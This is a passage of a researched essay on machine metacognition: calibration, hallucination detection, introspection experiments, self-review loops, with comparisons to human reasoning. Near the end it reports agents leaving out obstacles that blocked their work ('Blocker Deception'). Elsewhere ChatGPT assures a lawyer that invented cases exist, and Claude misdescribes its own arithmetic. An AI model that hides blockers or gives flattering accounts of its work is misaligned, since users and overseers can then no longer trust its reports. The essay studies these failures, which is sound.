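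Direct comparisons between people and models are hard to interpret. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions about conspiracy theories, folklore and popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Nagel reports a human score of 94%, against 58% for the best model in 2021 and about 60% for GPT-4 in 2023. The questions invite common false answers, so a system indifferent to truth should do badly on them. But the test's designers chose them to expose weaknesses in models, which makes the test unfair to models in the way that a test made of visual illusions would be unfair to people. The models are also several generations old, so we can't infer from the gap how people and current models compare.

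### Does reflection correct people's errors?

Even if healthy people have better information about their own memories, they may not use it well when they stop to think. Philosophers disagree about whether reflection helps. Ernest Sosa thinks that it makes our beliefs more reliable, and that the knowledge it produces is more admirable than instinctive knowledge. Others hold that a belief isn't knowledge unless it would survive some test of reflection. Hilary Kornblith, whose work Nagel examines, thinks that reflection more often makes people surer of what they already believed, and calls it "almost useless for improving our reliability". He argues that when we ask ourselves why we believe something, we infer plausible reasons and mistake the inference for direct observation of our own minds.

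The face and stocking experiments both fit that description, but they test whether people can report the causes of a preference. No face or stocking was the correct choice, so the experiments don't show that reflection fails to correct errors. Kornblith needs evidence about questions with right and wrong answers.

Nagel discusses some similar errors in people. When people read a description of Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist, they tend to judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Twenty-minute lessons on the relevant rules of logic or probability didn't help people with problems of this kind, but lessons on resisting the first answer that came to mind helped a great deal. So people already had the knowledge they needed, much as GPT-4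 already had the information to reject its own false factors. But because the lessons came before the answers, their success is evidence for thinking before answering, whereas Kornblith's complaint is mainly about examining a belief that one already holds.

People and models don't always respond to the same prompts, either. The prompt "Let's think step by step" had helped GPT-4, but when Nicolas Yax and colleagues gave it to online workers, it made no significant difference to their scores on a test of problems with tempting wrong answers.

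Nagel accepts much of what Kornblith says about people thinking alone. If someone has just worked through a sound argument, remembering its steps explains the belief accurately but doesn't make it any more accurate. If the belief was a mistake, a person alone tends to find more arguments for it. She found the same pattern in GPT-4, which explained an answer well if it had written out its steps and badly if it had not. Unlike Kornblith, she thinks the main value of reflection is social, because people who spell out their reasons give others a chance to find the mistake, and people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own.

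Results from the Wason selection task support her. In a typical version, people see four cards showing a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. They must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is the vowel and the odd number, but most people leave out the odd number. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people working alone got a task of this kind right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Some groups succeeded even though their members had begun by arguing over two wrong answers. So when critics contrast a model's unchecked output with careful human thought, part of the difference may be that other people checked the human's work.

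## Does anything inside a model register that it does not know?

People have a feeling of knowing, which roughly predicts what they could recognize, and a language model might have something comparable. GPT-5-mini's refusals on SimpleQA are not conclusive evidence of this, because the model may just have declined questions that looked obscure. To find out whether models keep track of what they know, researchers have asked them to judge their own answers, compared their answers over repeated attempts, and searched their internal activity for signs of uncertainty.

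### Asking a model to judge its answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced the most direct method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability that the model gave to "(A)" is its P(True). For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

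Models judged short answers better when the prompt also listed alternatives, but the lists helped less with long answers. In one example, five "brainstormed" answers, two of them Thomas Jefferson, come before the question of whether James Monroe was the third US president. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being true, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Models of every size were worse at judging a large model's answers than a small model's, perhaps because a better model makes more plausible mistakes.

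P(True) is a judgment about the world. A model can work out whether Monroe was the third president without knowing anything about itself, and these models had no explicit way to tell whether they had written the answer. The researchers therefore also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. A model answered each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of those answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". An extra output on the network then learned to predict the label from the question alone.

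On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. The same predictor's AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing story passages, where it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Adding LAMBADA and other tasks to the training raised its AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.853.

P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. General difficulty can't explain this difference, so it is better evidence of self-monitoring than the high score on trivia.

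### Grouping answers by meaning

A model that is guessing will often guess differently next time, as DeepSeek did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, letting chance affect its choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
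3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group, and semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p ln p

Suppose that five of a model's ten answers give a birthday of 3 July, three give 15 June and two give 1 January. Then

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

The score would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same day, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each gave a different day.

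The grouping matters because a model can express one answer in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital is Paris" three times. Grouping these answers by meaning gives an entropy of 0, whereas counting each wording separately would give 1.09 and make the model look less sure of Paris than of the birthday.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for a measure based on wording. However, the method can group answers incorrectly. When some of a model's answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others gave it as 1 October 1998, the method put them in separate groups and counted the difference as uncertainty.

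Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to catch answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. Like Kalai and colleagues' comparison of two answers, the score misses a misconception that a model repeats every time.

Semantic entropy also doesn't show that the model registers its own uncertainty. The researchers calculate the score from ten separate runs, and no single run has access to the other nine. In the same way, someone who rolls a die ten times can measure how much the results vary, though nothing in the die keeps track of that.

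### Probing a single answer

A single run could still contain some sign of doubt in the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked for such a sign with probes in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They marked each of a model's answers right or wrong and recorded the activations at a chosen layer and token. The probe learned a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. They then tested the probe on new questions.

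They found that the signal's strength depends on which token the probe reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford", whereas most earlier methods would have examined the end of the reply. The table gives the probes' AUROC for two of the models.

| Where the probe looked | Trivia, Mistral | Trivia, Llama 3 | Math, Mistral | Math, Llama 3 |
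|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| End of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| The answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The model's activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything, contained some information about whether it would answer correctly. A probe on those activations might partly be detecting obscure questions, as P(IK) might.

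The probes transferred poorly to new kinds of task. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten question sets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance, but they rarely did better than a simple score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. When they did, the training and test tasks mostly needed similar skills, as with two sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill, and no universal one. A probe trained on trivia therefore may not catch errors in legal advice.

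A probe can show that activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

### When a name seems familiar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, ran this kind of test on Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

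Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One pair separated "Michael Jordan" from "Michael Joordan", and the film *12 Angry Men* from the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*. The researchers could strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model made it refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the network made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer.

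These features therefore influence whether the model answers. But the interventions were large, about twice the size of the model's normal activations. The effects were also weaker when Ferrando and colleagues repeated the experiments in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They had found the features in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, yet the same features controlled refusals in the finished assistant. Pretraining had apparently taught the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training then linked that distinction to saying "I don't know".

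Anthropic's blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features pushes Claude to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question is about someone Claude knows well, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress this default and Claude answers. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate those features, so Claude declines. When the researchers activated them artificially in response to the Batkin question, Claude replied that he plays chess.

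The pathway can also fail without any interference. If Claude recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question, the familiar name may suppress the default, and Claude makes something up. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. The known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and Claude declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them. This may help explain why models so often invent references, since a question about a well-known researcher's publications combines a familiar name with details the model may not have learned. Overclaiming in people seems to work in a similar way.

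Familiarity is probably only part of how Claude decides whether to answer. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The researchers also needed strong interventions to change Claude's behavior, and activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan. Still, the two teams found the same general pattern in Gemma, Llama and Claude, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model.

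### Errors that look like knowledge

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an associated hallucination, because a strong but misleading association produces it. If the model knows nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston and writes that she was born in Portland, the paper calls the error unassociated.

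To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the tokens after it and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Llama 3 8B made 8,787 errors, of which 1,406 (16%) were associated.

Methods for detecting hallucinations worked well on Llama's unassociated errors, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. On its associated errors, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69, and the low end of that range is no better than guessing. The researchers also trained models to decline questions the models had got wrong and still answer those they had got right. The models learned to decline 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated errors.

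Associated errors resemble right answers partly because they are defined as errors that depend on the name as strongly as right answers do. But Cheang and colleagues also disrupted other parts of the network, which they had not used to sort the errors, and associated errors still responded like right answers. They concluded that the activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether what it recalls is true.

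Associated errors are more common with well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about 29% of the errors in this group were associated. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, an average over all subjects may understate how often they encounter errors that are hard to detect.

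Orgad and colleagues trained probes that had a similar weakness. They sorted trivia questions by how the model had failed, using 30 of its answers to each question. The probes could recognize questions that had produced more than ten different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model had given the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. Both studies used small models, so larger ones may contain signals that these lack. However, Liu and colleagues cite research in which Simhi and colleagues consistently found high-certainty hallucinations across models and tasks.

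### The cost of an imperfect signal

A partial signal can still be useful if the model declines the questions on which its confidence is lowest. But published AUROCs fall well short of perfect separation between correct and incorrect answers. Yona and colleagues call this shortfall the discrimination gap and simulate abstention to show its effect.

If a model would answer 75 of 100 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly, meeting a 5% error target at an AUROC of 0.71 means withholding 39 of the 75 correct answers. Yona and colleagues count the 5% as a share of all questions, including those the model declines, so the error rate among the answers it gives is higher, as the table shows.

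| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
| Target of 5 errors, AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 12% |
| Target of 5 errors, AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 8% |

In the second row, the model declines most of the questions, and about one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong. To reduce that share to 5%, it would have to decline many more. If the model answers only when its confidence score is above t, the curves behind the simulation imply that it keeps a share 1 − t^1.8 of the right answers and (1 − t)^1.3 of the wrong ones. The error rate among the given answers falls to 5% only when t is about 0.985, which leaves only about 2 of the 75 right answers. This result depends on the extreme end of a simulated curve, so a real model could do much better or worse. But it shows that "a 5% error rate" can be very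 misleading unless we know which answers it covers.

According to Yona and colleagues, the loss of right answers falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which no published method has reached on questions that depend heavily on knowledge. They suspect that models lack the information needed to separate all their true answers from their false ones. They therefore want models to give uncertain answers with a warning instead of declining to answer, which would keep many of the 39 right answers.

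The opposing view is that the information exists and researchers need better ways to read it. Orgad and colleagues raised the AUROC on Mistral's trivia answers from 0.71 to 0.85 just by examining a different token. In the simulation, the same improvement would let the model give 54 right answers instead of 36. Yona and colleagues accept that better probes might help, but they doubt that one signal of truth covers every obscure fact, because probes transfer poorly. Poor transfer is good evidence against a single signal but weaker evidence that the information is missing, since a model could have separate signals for different subjects.

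### Acting on the signal

A model may also fail to use information that it has. Orgad and colleagues had Mistral answer each question 30 times and used a probe to choose among the answers. On some kinds of trivia question, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the usual ways of picking an answer. The gains were large where right and wrong answers had appeared about equally often, so the model's activations could indicate the right answer even when the model did not give it more often than wrong ones. But the probe had an advantage because it was trained on answers that people or software had marked right or wrong.

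More capable models also often claim knowledge that they don't have. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate sessions, whether they knew the answers. The percentages below follow from the rates they published.

| Model | Claimed to know, when its answer was right | Claimed to know, when its answer was wrong | d′ |
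|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

d′ measures how far apart the two percentages are on the scale of a normal distribution, and is 0 if they are equal. If confidence followed normal curves with equal spread, a d′ of 0.95 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.75, within the usual published range. In all three models, the claim to know carried some information, but each model still claimed to know most of the answers it got wrong. These models have since had several successors.

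Training can strengthen the link. Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a small model and moved its weights toward the copies that answered correctly and judged their own knowledge correctly. This raised the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02. The self-knowledge training used only real trivia, but models also became better at judging whether they knew fictional facts that the researchers had taught them earlier. They had therefore probably learned something more general than which trivia questions tend to be hard.

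Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Joglekar and colleagues, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, in which models learned to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules but not to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't learn to report an error that it doesn't represent internally. That fits the associated errors, which models seldom learned to avoid even when trained to do so. It fits the unassociated errors less well, since models learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to them. For those errors, the models may already have had an internal signal that the confession training failed to connect to their reports.

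These results bear on whether models respond to reasons. When Claude invented a paper for Karpathy, its known-name features were weaker than for Jordan, so there was some basis for doubt, but it didn't change the answer. When a small model places Obama's birth in Chicago, researchers have found little in its activity to distinguish the error from a learned fact. Such a model may have no reason to doubt its answer without outside evidence, such as a search result.

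## Can a model report how sure it is and how it reached an answer?

Even if a model's activations contain a sign of doubt, its users see only text. They can ask the model how sure it is, how it reached an answer, or what it did during a task. We can check its stated confidence against its answers on repeated attempts, its explanation against the computation inside the network, and its account of the task against a log of its actions. A model that gives one kind of report accurately may not give the others accurately.

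### Matching the wording to the confidence

Yona and colleagues want models to express "faithful uncertainty", where the wording of an answer matches how likely the model is to give the same answer again. A model would say "I am confident" if another attempt would probably agree, and "I'm not sure" if another attempt might well conflict.

To measure a model's confidence in an answer A, researchers ask the question k more times and count the replies that contradict A:

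confidence = 1 − (contradicting replies)/k

They compare this with the answer's decisiveness, which is the probability that a reader would give to A being true, judging only by how the model worded it. For a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Researchers usually have another language model rate how decisive an answer is. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash gave short answers ratings that correlated at 0.88 with people's ratings.

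The examples in the table show how faithfulness differs from being right. The percentages are illustrative.

| Question | Confidence | Wording and how sure it sounds | Right? | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Kalai's birthday | 50% | "It's 3 July" (100%) | No | 0.5 |
| Adam Kalai's birthday | 50% | "Perhaps 3 July, but I'm not sure" (50%) | No | 1.0 |
| Barack Obama's birthplace | 100% | "Chicago" (100%) | No | 1.0 |
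| Capital of France | 100% | "Perhaps Paris, but I'm not sure" (50%) | Yes | 0.5 |

The false statement about Obama gets a perfect score because the model would repeat it every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" but still count them as hallucinations. They think the only way to remove them is to give models more knowledge.

Yona and colleagues think faithful uncertainty is easier to achieve than eliminating errors, since a model needs information only about itself. If its confidence is 60%, it has to detect that and choose words that convey it, whether or not 60% of such answers are true. But the confidence score, like semantic entropy, is calculated from many attempts, so a model writing one answer has to predict the score from the signs of doubt available in a single run.

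Training a model to express its uncertainty faithfully is also difficult. Most text on the internet sounds authoritative, so developers have to supply examples of hedging, but the right hedge depends on what each model knows. Training a model to write "I don't know" about a fact it does know teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, which would look like faithful uncertainty but wouldn't depend on how sure the model is.

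### How current models score

Researchers compare models using conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which averages faithfulness evenly over all confidence levels from 0% to 100%. According to Yona and colleagues, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 out of 1, mainly because they sound sure even when their answers vary.

Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but by their formula, a model that sounded 50% sure of everything would be off by only 0.25 on average and would score 0.75. Its wording still wouldn't help users decide which answers to doubt. Current scores therefore show that models sound too certain, but a higher score wouldn't be enough to show that their hedges are informative.

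A faithful model can also get a low score. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calculates cMFG by dividing confidence into ten equal bands. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) points out that a band with no answers counts as 0.5. If a model's confidence was always above 60% and its wording always matched, four bands would score 1 and six would score 0.5, for an average of 0.7. The second paper therefore proposes a revised score that covers only the range of confidence a model actually uses. Its ranking of the methods it compared was broadly the same under the revised score.

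Liu and colleagues report that faithfulness improves consistently with a prompt that tells a model it has good metacognition, and with training that also rewards a model for judging its own performance accurately. The prompt contains no information about any particular question, so if the new hedges fall on the answers that vary most, the model must already have had some information about which answers those were. But hedging uniformly can also raise the score, so we would need to check where the hedges fall.

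### How Claude explained a sum

In the same 2025 post that described Claude's response to familiar names, Anthropic compared the model's explanation of how it solved a problem with the computation it performed. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out its working. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit exactly. The network then combined the two results. For example, if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

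When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing sums during training.

Claude's explanation therefore gave a correct way to add the numbers but misdescribed how Claude had added them. It resembles the reasons shoppers gave for choosing between identical stockings. The explanation was partly right, because the last digit did depend on the 6 and the 9, but Claude doesn't seem to have carried a 1.

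If Claude got the answer by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, which together determine the sum, then it did calculate, although its explanation of how was false. The example doesn't show how far this way of adding extends. A network could store the last digit of the sum for all 100 pairs of single digits, much as people memorize that 6 + 9 = 15, and longer sums would also need a more precise estimate. The researchers also felt that their tracing method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

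A model that writes out the carrying before it gives an answer may actually be using the schoolbook method. Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the sum.

### Reporting what influenced a choice

Models have done better at reporting how much different factors influenced their choices. In *Worth the Weight*, a study that Liu and colleagues discuss, 436 people and several models chose between homes that differed in six attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights implied by the choices. GPT-4o's reports were significantly less accurate than people's, but those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate.

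This accuracy could come from inference rather than introspection, which here means reporting an internal state by accessing it, without inferring it from outward behavior. A model that can see its earlier choices could work out the weights from them, as an onlooker would. It could also assume that it values what most home buyers value, and be right because it learned its preferences from text that people wrote. A more capable model would probably be better at both kinds of inference, so the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 doesn't have to come from better introspection.

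In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make many kinds of choices using randomly generated weights, so the models couldn't infer the weights from what people usually prefer. They then asked for the weights in a new session, where the models couldn't infer them from their earlier choices either. The models still reported the weights accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate.

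The models must therefore have had some knowledge that they couldn't get from the question. But training could have stored a fact such as "I care a lot about floor space" alongside the tendency to choose large homes. A model could then recall the fact without observing any decision, just as someone can know they are impatient without noticing it at that moment.

### Injecting a thought

Researchers can test whether models can report their current state by creating that state themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To find a pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request with other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated question.

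In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before writing the word for the injected concept, and it had to identify the concept. If it had written the word first, it could have noticed that it was writing about, say, bread for no reason and inferred the injection from that.

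At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials with no injection. In some failed trials, the concept clearly affected the model even though it didn't report the injection. When Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, Claude denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey tested two simpler explanations:

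- **The injection might make Claude more likely to say yes to anything.** He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answers no, and it didn't say yes more often.
- **Claude might claim to detect a thought so that it could talk about the concept.** He changed the prompt to let Claude discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which removed the need for such a claim. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

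The results depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognized the concept. Even the successful replies may be partly invented. For instance, Claude described one injected thought as "overly intense", but the experiment can't show whether that phrase corresponds to anything in the network.

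Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. He gave Claude an unrelated sentence, asked which word came to mind, and replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually said it was an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" before the reply, Claude was more likely to say it had meant it, and sometimes made up a reason, like the people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen. Injecting an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting "bread" only after the reply didn't have this effect. Claude was therefore using its earlier activations, as well as the text, to judge whether the word was its own.

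This judgment depended most on a layer just past the middle of the network, while detecting injected thoughts depended on one about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that models probably have several narrow mechanisms, and he found no evidence of a general ability to inspect their own states.

Other researchers have found the effect in openly available models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and two larger models, but the results changed greatly and inconsistently with the wording of the prompt. Adding a document about introspection raised the Qwen model's accuracy but reduced that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 38%.

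### Is it introspection or a reaction to something unusual?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that results like these don't establish introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. The model's report must depend on internal states in a way that no one could work out from the input alone (privileged access). The model must also represent something about its own representations, such as "I produced this answer by guessing" (second-order computation). Simply using an internal state isn't enough, since a model relies on its activations even to label a film review as positive, which nobody would call introspection.

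Lindsey's injection test meets the privileged-access condition, because nothing in the input reveals which trials include an injection. But a model that could detect only that something was unusual would score the same as one that could detect that someone had altered its activations, because both are true on exactly the same trials.

Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that were unusual in a different way. In their "gaslight" condition, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but they didn't change its activations. They used openly available models because they couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models.

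Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the choice was between an injected thought and no intervention. They seldom reported an injection on normal trials and detected a fair share of real injections, but they also labeled gaslight trials as injections. When the models had to choose among an altered prompt, altered activations and no intervention, Llama performed near chance and chose altered activations too often, while Qwen was strongly biased toward "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed when there were three options.

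These failures don't rule out introspection. A prompt about an obsession probably makes the concept more active inside the network, so a model that reported an injected thought could be right about its state but wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. They conclude that success in the original test doesn't demonstrate introspection, because a general reaction to anything unusual would explain that success.

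Lindsey had already suggested such a mechanism, in which part of the network responds when activations differ from those expected for the context. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether the models' behavior counts as introspection than about what the models did. Lindsey also requires a model to represent its own state, but he acknowledges that his evidence for this is indirect. Singh and colleagues think settling the question will require evidence about the mechanism inside the network.

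Singh and colleagues also examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' own activations. In one, a model sees a false claim, such as "Rome is the capital of France", and the researchers measure how strongly its activations favor Paris or Rome. They sort the results into three groups, and the model has to learn from examples how to assign each case to a group. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time for the true answer and 42% for the false one. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only the network's initial encodings of the words "France" and "Rome", before any processing of the sentence. It scored 57% and 50%, so a model could do this task without access to its later activations. They suggest that the classifier was picking up something simple, such as how common each name is.

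A general reaction to anything unusual could still help a model monitor itself if its ordinary mistakes triggered that reaction. The injection experiments don't test whether they do, because the researchers created the disturbance. The errors that are hardest to detect, such as a small model's claim that Obama was born in Chicago, might not trigger it. A model may also be able to report doubt without introspecting. Lindsey notes that Claude's mechanism for recognizing names seems to work separately from the one that retrieves facts about the people named, so Claude could say that it doesn't know someone without inspecting what it remembers.

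### Leaving out the obstacles

Models increasingly work as agents, which search files, run programs and then tell the user what they did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests these models, released in November 2026, failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

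A model can report a missing file without introspection, because an agent that tries to open one normally receives an error message, which becomes part of the text it is working from. To report this truthfully, the model must keep track of that message and include it in the final report. The success of the added instructions suggests that the models often had the information and left it out, which is a failure of control more than of monitoring. In the remaining cases, a model may have lost track of the obstacle during a long task, or filled the gap in some other way and treated the problem as solved.

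OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses such behavior under the heading "Blocker Deception". An omission misleads the user whatever its cause, but it doesn't show that the model intended to deceive. Training could produce the same behavior without that intention if graders preferred reports of finished work and didn't check whether the work was complete. Accuracy tests similarly reward a guess over "I don't know".

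Instructions to mention obstacles could also make a model report minor or imaginary ones, just as a general instruction to hedge can make it express doubt about everything. To check for this, developers can compare the model's reports with the log of its actions and count the obstacles it left out and the ones it made up.

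## Does reviewing its own answer make a model more accurate?

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who cited cases that ChatGPT had invented, asked ChatGPT to check them. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, quotes his questions "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. The court that had supposedly decided the case had no record of it.

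A careful review could have caught several errors in the opinion that ChatGPT wrote. The opinion starts with the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight. Its docket number and page reference belong to other cases.

ChatGPT's reply may not have misled Schwartz. His first affidavit suggested that the reply had reassured him before he submitted the cases. He later said that he had asked only after the court threatened to sanction the colleague who had signed the filing, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was answering "without regard for the truth". Castel found these accounts contradictory. The exchange was also a poor test of whether a model can review its own answers, since Schwartz asked yes/no questions, apparently in the conversation that had produced the cases.

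### Draft, feedback and revision

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model act as writer, critic and editor:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It receives the task and the draft, and writes specific feedback on what to change.
3. It receives the draft and the feedback, and writes a new version.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it finds nothing more to change, or for up to four rounds.

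In one example, a model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. When it reviewed the program, it wrote that this was slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 would give the same result. It then revised the program to use the formula.

Across seven tasks and three models, the loop raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. The table gives GPT-4's results.

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
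|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a passage | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Many of these scores don't measure accuracy. The two for conversation show how often judges preferred each version, which is why they add up to 100. A judge can prefer a livelier reply even if the original reply contained no mistake. Mathematics is the only task on the list where each problem has a single right answer, and the gain there was close to zero.

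The reason is that the models seldom noticed their mistakes. When ChatGPT reviewed its mathematics, it wrote that "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although only 74.8% of its first answers were right. Even if it objected only to wrong answers, it must have approved at least three-quarters of its errors. The gain rose above five points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, so the models could repair some mistakes once these were pointed out.

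### Turning a draft into questions

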